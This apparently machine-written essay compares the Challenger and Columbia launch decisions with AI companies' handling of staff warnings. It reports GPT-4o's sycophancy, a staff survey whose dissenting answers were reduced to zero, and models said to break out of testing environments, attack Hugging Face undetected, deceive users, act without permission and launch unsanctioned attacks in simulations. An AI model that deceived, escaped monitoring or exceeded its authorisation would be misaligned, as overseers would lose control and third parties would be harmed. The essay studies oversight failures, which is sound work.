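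Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. The board counted three separate requests and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to an extract published by Spaceflight Now. The chair of the group that analysed launch film made the first request to Wayne Hale, a manager, who agreed to look into getting images from the military.

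The other two requests came from the team assessing the debris strike. A contractor's manager phoned the head of shuttle systems integration. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, emailed a manager in the engineering directorate. Neither request went through the mission's chain of command. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images. She did not trace the request back to Rocha's team, and NASA withdrew its inquiry to the Defense Department.

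*Decision Making at NASA* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, explains that managers wanted the team to show a mandatory need for pictures, but the team needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. Furniss reported at the time that the board's chairman told Congress bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. Nobody knows whether pictures would have saved the crew.

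Without pictures, the team had to estimate the damage using a computer model based on tests with much smaller debris. The title of one of its briefing slides, which the board reproduced in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), said the test data indicated "conservatism", which in engineering means a margin of safety. A line further down described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database". Below that, near the bottom, the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests.

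The engineers had disclosed the problem, but a busy manager reads titles and conclusions first. When another manager summarised the analysis aloud for Ham's team, the discussion centred on the conclusion that there was no threat to the flight and left out the uncertainty behind it. An AI company's test report could fail in the same way if its summary gives a low risk rating and only an appendix explains that the testers had two days with the model.

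Objectors can also soften their own message. On the morning of the Challenger launch, engineers at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice from the launch pad could hit it. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division from California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. One of them, Robert Glaysher, recalled telling NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich, at NASA, remembered hearing only that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go. He also recalled that Glaysher had not asked NASA to stop the launch.

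The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but it also thought NASA had not given the concern enough weight. The ice turned out not to have caused the accident. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, said that the question at a launch conference is whether you are go or no-go, and that "maybe" isn't an answer. A chair should ask for a plain verdict and the reasons for it. A decision-maker learns more from "No-go, because we have never launched with this much ice" than from the verdict or the reason alone.

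### Normalization of deviance

By January 1986, Challenger's managers had seen damaged O-rings many times and every shuttle had come back, so they did not think they were ignoring a known danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied that history in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. In what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, engineers find a result that departs from what the design allows, analyse it, decide that the risk is acceptable and fly again. When the next flight returns safely, they come to expect that result, and a slightly worse one later seems like a small step.

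There is good evidence that warnings about the space shuttle's O-rings lost force before the Challenger launch. From December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a primary seal had failed on one flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six launches in a row before Challenger's. Aldrich told the commission that later readiness reviews mentioned O-ring erosion only as another instance that was "not of concern", and that the booster project had not logged it as an anomaly.

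Even Boisjoly had partly accepted the O-ring damage. He testified that earlier tests had given him a "comfort basis of continuing to fly" as long as conditions stayed within past experience. The 53°F limit he and his colleagues proposed was the O-ring temperature on the flight with the worst soot, so in their strongest objection they still treated that flight as barely acceptable.

Past success was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96²⁴). A run of safe AI launches is similarly limited evidence that the next one will be safe, particularly when each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

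Concern about foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank faded in a similar way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, and that early engineers considered foam loss dangerous. Over many flights, NASA came to treat foam strikes mainly as a repair job between missions.

The Rogers Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with Challenger's booster joints, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk, while NASA played it down in briefings. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell their superiors, and this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly called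 the private discussion at Thiokol an "unethical decision-making forum".

The two readings imply different remedies. If managers hid a danger they understood, a company should hold them to account. If they believed the launch was safe, replacing them with other honest people would not help much, because the new managers would inherit the same history of accepted damage.

Vaughan's account seems right about why the boosters were still flying in 1986, but less convincing about the evening before the launch. The engineers did not regard the cold as normal and said so repeatedly, but managers overruled them. The concept is also easy to apply after an accident. Organisations often accept odd results that turn out to be harmless, and those cases are rarely written about. A useful test has to work before anyone knows the outcome, for example by checking whether reviewers move a limit each time a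 result crosses it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 warns of this danger, describing a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. For that reason, Anthropic's staff declined to treat one biology test as strong evidence of safety. They also reported that the model had passed most of the tests meant to rule out the ability to automate AI research, and that they would probably stop using those tests. Dropping them could look like NASA's waivers, but it is defensible because passing such a test only shows that the test can no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence about whether the model had the ability.

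### When five dissenting answers become none

The other evidence was mainly a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 would be more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to the tools around it. The company relied on this survey when it determined in February 2026 that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

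Eleven of the 16 people answered that this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted all five people in the minority and reported that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the system card, including in its conclusions about the risk, the company gave the result as none of the 16.

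There is a good case for contacting the five. Some had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Asking people what they meant is sensible when the question is hard, and a reviewer who ignored five surprising answers would do a worse job. Outsiders can criticise the follow-up only because Anthropic described it and published the original split.

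It reports follow-up only with the people whose answers pointed towards more risk. Such one-sided checking can only lower the count of "yes" answers, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a fifth of the people on each side had misunderstood the question. Checking only the five who answered "yes" would change one answer to "no", leaving four. Checking all 16 would also change about two of the eleven "no" answers to "yes", for a total of about six.

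METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raised related concerns. METR had access to the survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the Risk Report. It also thought that staff might feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in a direct conversation than in a survey, although it saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case.

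The survey's design may have mattered more than the follow-up. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", which covered anything below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% counted the same as someone who put it at 1%. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" the higher safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%. It also doubted that staff could judge such things well, because it had found in its own trials that developers struggle to estimate how AI affects their work.

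METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but did not. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought the release was acceptable but responded "Yikes" to the reliance on a staff survey.

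Anthropic could have reached its decision without a count of zero. It had set no cutoff in advance and wrote that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many "yes" answers across most or all areas of its research. Five "yes" answers out of 16 might well have fallen short of that. The company could have reported "five of 16 at first, and one still unclear after follow-up" and explained why it was going ahead, which would have given readers a much better idea of how divided its staff had been.

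### Checks for each kind of loss

A review chair, or an outside assessor, can look for these losses before a launch:

- Ask what evidence would have stopped the launch. If the only answer is proof that the model is dangerous, the burden of proof has been reversed.
- List every request for more tests, data or time, with the name of whoever refused it and the reason. Then ask the people who made the requests whether the list is complete.
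- Show the decision-maker's summary to the people who first raised each concern, including any that managers consider resolved, and ask whether they still recognise it.
- Compare the results with the limits the company set for its earliest models as well as with the last launch, and count the waivers and retired tests in between.
- For any staff survey, put the first set of answers next to the final one, and check whether anyone questioned the majority as closely as the minority.

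## AI launches in which warnings were overridden or heeded

The officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch never heard about the engineers' temperature limit. At AI companies, several warnings reached people with the power to act on them, and some of those people went ahead anyway. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, because it published a fairly frank account of one of its mistakes and dozens of its employees have talked to reporters. This doesn't mean OpenAI overrides its staff more often than its rivals do.

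### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. Engineers built many candidate versions for the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation of what happened to the winning version, which staff called HH. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

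Before the release, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH out in conversation, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which researchers call sycophancy.

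OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, confirms that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. It also states that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. This is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy. The two accounts could both be accurate if the testers used the word among themselves but nobody included it in the results sent to the people deciding whether to launch.

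The evidence for launching looked strong. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally gave good results. So did the A/B tests, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to launch.

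The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying examples, including a user who reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told this user it was proud of them for "speaking your truth". By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

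The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to the March version, GG, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH is unlikely to account for most of these cases because it was available for only a few days. The count also doesn't establish that the chatbot caused each crisis.

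### Why the measurements missed the fault

OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI then ran A/B tests that judged the model by thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they used it. The tests therefore shared a bias with the training. Suppose users approve of 70% of plain answers and 76% of flattering ones. A version that has learned to flatter will score six points higher, just as it would if it had become more useful. Testing it on a hundred times as many users would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't show whether flattery or usefulness caused it.

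People also rate an answer moments after reading it, whereas encouraging someone's delusion harms them over weeks. In its first statement about the episode, quoted by Georgetown Law, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The remaining checks could also miss sycophancy. The offline evaluations covered subjects such as maths, coding and general chat, and a model that flatters users can still do well at maths. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users rather than ChatGPT praising an ordinary user's bad idea.

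OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not added any of that work to its launch process. Testing the model on a few hundred prompts containing bad business ideas might have given OpenAI a measurement to go with the impression that the model "felt off".

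The testers' impression also deserved more weight than its vagueness might suggest. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and testers report an odd feeling about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Such a report then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31% (0.06 ÷ 0.195). Good A/B results should not lower that figure, because users would like a flattering model at least as much as a sound one. A 31% chance may not justify abandoning an update, but it easily justifies spending a few days asking the testers for examples.

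Those numbers are invented, and OpenAI's defence would depend on the real ones. If its testers find something slightly off about every new version, a decision-maker learns nothing from the remark. OpenAI has not published how often its testers find something off.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception, unreliability and personality problems, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B test results look good.

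Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its fixes. The company had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also listed basic unanswered questions, including who had authorised the April update.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. But the same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The incentive that had favoured HH remained, which is a reason to worry about the promise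 but isn't evidence that OpenAI broke it.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was too deceptive. The company had said in May 2025 that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, so its practice seems to have changed. But in this case its staff had measured the model's faults. OpenAI had also promised to stop a launch when the scores look good but the testers are uneasy, which is harder, and there seems to be no public example of it doing that.

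### Two emails about monitoring

The next warning was about how OpenAI tested its models, before any decision about releasing them. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report of September 29 that two employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

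Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that the breakout went undetected for months, a kind of failure that weak monitoring would allow.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, includes OpenAI's response. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. Pusateri added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

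The Times saw the messages, so the evidence of a warning doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. Readers also can't tell how specific the emails were, or whether the monitoring they asked for would have caught the breakout. An executive who receives many such messages can't act on all of them, and testing a model for dangerous abilities is also safety work, which a company might reasonably want to finish soon.

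As the Times described it, the executives overrode the warning rather than ignoring it. They responded by talking about the release date and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. This was poor reasoning, because a deadline is not evidence that a test is secure.

OpenAI's published launch procedure also did not cover this case, because the danger came from the tests themselves, which ran before there was a report to dispute. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was less involved.

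### GPT-6.1 Astra: a warning that stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on September 28, reported that the company was dropping the model because of concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

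OpenAI had good reasons to release Astra 6.1. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users responded to the decision to scrap it by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, called it a delay. *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) said that OpenAI would not release the model. These accounts differ less than they seem to because, according to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6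 on the same base model while it worked on the faults.

Almost everything outsiders know about this decision comes from OpenAI, mainly from Jain. The Associated Press did not name the researchers who objected or the person who made the final decision. Because OpenAI never released the model, nobody will find out what harm it would have done. Jackson thought the decision was unlikely to be a publicity stunt, since many people who work on AI sincerely fear it and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

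OpenAI's choice of comparison also raises doubt, because Jain compared GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability had prompted OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI had released Astra weeks earlier with restrictions. According to TNW (2026), the model refused to write working demonstrations of security flaws, safety systems could interrupt suspicious work, and business customers had no access until an administrator turned it on.

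After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But on the day OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson wrote that the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had said were real.

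The zero on OpenAI's test was therefore less reassuring than it looked. OpenAI had already conceded the general point on September 9, when it changed its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A company that asks only whether a new model is worse than the last one will also miss any fault that both models share.

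### What differed between the three OpenAI cases

| | GPT-4o update | Monitoring of tests | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the warning | Testers' impressions | Two employees' judgement | Poor results on alignment tests |
| Reason to go ahead | Good test scores and happy users | Release date | Stronger abilities, planned October release |
| Timing | Final checks before release | Months before the breakout | Days or weeks before release |
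| Who spoke for the concern | The team responsible for tone | Two employees, by email | Researchers, then the head of safety systems |
| Outside pressure for caution | Little | Little | Strong |
| Decision | Launch | Continue testing without new measures | No release |

Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most in OpenAI's decisions to heed one warning and override two. The cases fit the idea that OpenAI acted on warnings backed by numbers and overrode hunches, but every other row of the table also separates GPT-6.1 from the two overrides, or nearly does.

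Timing probably explains the least about which objections succeeded. The GPT-6.1 researchers succeeded even though they objected late, when cancelling was hard, while the employees who wrote about monitoring failed despite writing early, when a change would have been easiest.

The authority of the people objecting may have mattered more. In the GPT-6.1 case, the head of safety systems put her name to the reasons. The objection to GPT-4o came from the company's own specialists in model behaviour, but the company overrode it, perhaps because they had no recognised power to block a launch.

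By September 2026, outside pressure had shifted towards caution. The week before the decision on GPT-6.1, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model known to be more deceptive would have been very hard to defend that week. A better test of whether OpenAI acts on warnings will be how it handles a vague objection when there is little outside pressure.

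Soon after the decision, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, which makes it less clear that the company had learned to listen. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its oversight bodies about the dismissals in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said that staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly until then, but that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press. OpenAI alleged a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The letter is one-sided, but its praise for the earlier culture is notable because the writers had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

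### Warnings at other companies, and older ones at OpenAI

Press reports describe similar warnings at Google, Microsoft and Meta, though in less detail and mostly from unnamed employees.

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tested the company's chatbot Bard before release had called it "a pathological liar". Bloomberg also reported that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team that found Bard unready. The manager replied that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

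The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned its partner Microsoft against rushing OpenAI's technology into the Bing search engine without more training. Microsoft went ahead, and in long conversations the new chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount.

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta employees in several departments had warned that the company's chatbots could engage in sexual role-play, including with minors. Meta said the Journal's own tests of the bots were manufactured, but it tightened the restrictions on accounts registered to minors.

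OpenAI faced schedule and commercial pressure over its launches before 2025. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

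The other episode began in 2020, when the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to offer chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought that supplying Replika was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025 it was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adult users of ChatGPT. A company that acts on a warning can still reverse itself years later, after many of the people who remember the reasons have left.

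### Separating the causes

**Mismatched evidence** mattered most in the GPT-4o case. The decision-makers had percentages from users and a brief qualitative judgment from experts, with no agreed way to compare them. This explains much less about the monitoring emails, since the executives' reported answer included no data. Where mismatched evidence is the main problem, a review chair can ask the objector what test result would prove them right, and then have someone run the test.

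The executives gave the **schedule** as their reason for not slowing the tests. Georgetown Law points out that two weeks before the GPT-4o update launched, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. There is no direct evidence that this affected the update. Schedule is probably the easiest cause to remove, because a company can ask for objections before it sets a launch date.

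Commercial pressure can do damage even without a deadline, because it influences what a company counts as success. A safety team that wins an argument about one launch can still face the same measure of success at the next. Turley told the Times that OpenAI's decision in early 2023 to begin tracking usage closely was controversial inside the company. By April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure, so HH's flattery counted as progress.

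Jackson proposes that governments assess models before release, because a company that holds a model back gives its rivals an opportunity. Government assessment would reduce the commercial pressure on the decision, but an assessor who relied on the same A/B results would also have approved HH.

**Divided responsibility** is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. It became an issue in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI reorganised its work on catastrophic risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI disputes this, and told TNW that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that senior staff now handle these areas separately. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to work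 on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety groups, superalignment and AGI readiness.

TNW set out a case for each reading. Warnings can pile up in a central risk team, far from the people who build the models, and moving the analysts closer to the engineers may help them get those warnings acted on. But no single team now sees every risk, and the people assessing a model may work beside those who want to ship it. Under the old arrangement, staff and regulators could also identify the specific team that had made the decision.

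The record since the change is short and mixed. OpenAI slowed Astra in early August, days after the reported split, and dropped GPT-6.1 in September. Having the subject leaders report to one head of safety may have made the September decision easier, because one person could speak for all of them. But two cautious decisions during a public crisis are weak evidence of how the arrangement will work when risks from different areas combine, or when a subject leader disagrees with Jain.

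### The warnings nobody hears about

All of these cases share a selection problem. An overridden warning usually becomes public because something went wrong afterwards. When a company launches over a tester's objection and nothing goes wrong, there is no postmortem or press coverage.

If the public hears mostly about the overridden objections that turned out to be right, objectors can seem far more reliable than they are. Suppose AI companies override 100 objections, of which 10 turn out to be right. If the public hears about 8 of those 10 and only 2 of the other 90, the objector was right in 80% of the cases the public knows about, but in only 10% of all cases. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the public cases can help explain how companies come to override sound warnings, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are sound.

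Warnings that companies accept are hard to count too. Zeff called the GPT-6.1 decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Such decisions may be more common than they look, since a company that delays a launch by two weeks after a tester's complaint has no particular reason to announce it. Once the company has fixed the fault or cancelled the model, even its own staff may never learn whether the tester was right.

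The companies could collect much of the missing data themselves. If a company logged every objection raised before its launches, what it decided and what happened next, it could work out how often its testers' hunches were right. In April 2025, that figure would have helped OpenAI decide how seriously to take the remark that HH felt off.

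## How to write an objection down

In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, had to sign a certificate for a space shuttle launch they had just voted against. Both crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote their own positions by hand. Neither note delayed the launch, but a reader can learn more from these two-sentence notes than from the remark that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off.

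### The certificate for STS-121

The two men objected to launching the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121 because of the foam on its fuel tank. Foam damage had destroyed Columbia in 2003, and on the next flight, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam broke off a different part of the tank. NASA removed that part. Its engineers were then most worried about the 37 ice-frost ramps, small foam covers that stop ice from forming on the tank's metal brackets, because they had found cracks under the foam. A redesigned ramp did worse than the old one in a wind tunnel, so managers decided to keep the old design for a few more flights. According to Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006), no shuttle had ever flown with a system that NASA formally rated an unacceptable risk.

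Harwood (2006) published both notes in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", but added that he would not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor also objected because of the risk to the vehicle, and wrote that he would not appeal the administrator's decision to accept it.

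Their position was consistent, though it confused reporters. Foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, but it could endanger the shuttle on the way home. If the crew found serious damage, they could live on the station for about 82 days, and NASA expected to have a rescue shuttle ready in six or seven weeks. O'Connor therefore thought the risk was unacceptable for the vehicle but acceptable for the crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, he also voted no-go partly to make sure that the administrator made the decision. The rescue shuttle was the weak point because it would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor agreed that launching it would be a tough call.

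The administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch and explained why at a briefing, which SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records in full. He didn't believe the ramps were as dangerous as the rating implied, since NASA had flown 114 missions without losing a shuttle to them. He also argued that waiting would leave too many station flights to fit in before the shuttles retired in 2010. This was a better schedule argument than the one OpenAI's executives reportedly gave when employees asked for more monitoring, because it made a claim about safety, that a delay now would cause more dangerous rushing later.

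Part of the disagreement was about the word "probable". The engineers had rated a catastrophe as probable over about 100 flights with the old ramps, while Griffin was thinking of the 16 or so flights that remained. If the ramps had a 1% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, a loss would be probable over 100 flights (63%) but not over 16 (15%). There would still be a 32% chance of no such loss in 114 flights. Both sides could have been right, and they would have found out how much they disagreed if each had written down a percentage and the number of flights it covered.

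A vote count alone would show that everyone on the review board except two people favoured launching. The certificate also shows that the two feared losing the shuttle, that they were relying on the station as a shelter, and that Griffin had accepted the risk. Scolese limited his statement to "this mission", so nobody could fairly cite it to support a later flight that couldn't reach the station.

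The notes lack evidence, a probability and any way to tell later who was right. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center did better on the last point. They predicted four foam losses from the ramps during the launch, and a safety panel included the prediction in its written findings, according to Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread*. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely. One safe flight is little evidence of whether the risk was acceptable, but NASA could compare the number of foam losses with the prediction.

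### NASA's formal dissent procedure

O'Connor and Scolese could write on the certificate because their jobs required them to sign it. Most engineers never sign one, but NASA has a separate procedure that anyone can use. NASA (2020) describes it in a governance handbook, which was amended in December 2023 and has a printed expiry date of January 2025.

The handbook gives a team member three choices about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The third is for people who judge that a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Preferences don't qualify. An earlier NASA guide, *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, gives "I would not do it that way if I were making the decision" as an example of what to leave out of a dissent.

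The dissenter must specifically ask for the dissent to go on record. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, followed by each side's position, reasons and recommendation. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of NASA slides, also calls for the memo to state the impacts of each position and for a representative of each view to approve it. The two sides present their views together to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal from there.

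Agreeing on the facts first is probably the best part of the procedure. Before the Challenger launch, a joint list might have begun with "we know of no test of the complete seal below 40°F", which the engineers and the managers could both have signed. The lack of data would then have been much harder to treat as a weakness in the engineers' case alone.

But objectors have to negotiate the list with the people they are opposing, and an odd early observation may be left out as a result. NASA also expects a dissent to rest on data. NASA (2020) explained in a letter to its centers that it had dropped the older name, "Dissenting Opinion", because "opinion" implied that a dissent could rest on something else. That standard could discourage an AI tester who has only a few strange transcripts. A simple fix is to add a second list for disputed facts.

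The same letter requires staff to document every formal dissent and report it at least two levels of management above the original decision. Each NASA center keeps a list of its dissents, with each one's current status and the management level it has reached. According to Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, the "technical authorities" are responsible for making sure the paperwork exists. They are senior engineering, safety and medical staff who are independent of the project.

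The procedure does not require someone who disagrees but supports the decision to leave any record, and that is roughly the position O'Connor and Scolese reached. NASA has a record of their reasons because the certificate needed their signatures. Hyde and colleagues describe a related problem called "churn". In its most common form, strong disagreement continues after a programme has accepted a risk because nobody has filed a formal dissent to force a resolution. An AI company could reduce both problems by letting staff record a disagreement without escalating it.

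### Footnotes in intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies jointly produce reports called National Intelligence Estimates, and an agency that disagrees with the others can "take a footnote". *An Intelligence Role for the Footnote* (Alexander, 2007) explains that this is a note of major disagreement with an otherwise agreed estimate. It can run to several paragraphs.

The best-known example is in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq. Most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, mainly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, disagreed, and its dissent appears in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002).

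INR thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets. It pointed out that Energy Department experts considered them poorly suited to enrichment, and that Iraq wanted a very large number of them and was making unusually little effort to hide the purchases. INR was also careful not to overclaim, writing that Iraq might be rebuilding its programme but that the evidence was "inadequate to support such a judgment". The Energy Department agreed with INR about the tubes but with the majority about the programme. Because each agency specified which claim it disputed, readers could see that the main evidence for the programme was in more doubt than the programme itself.

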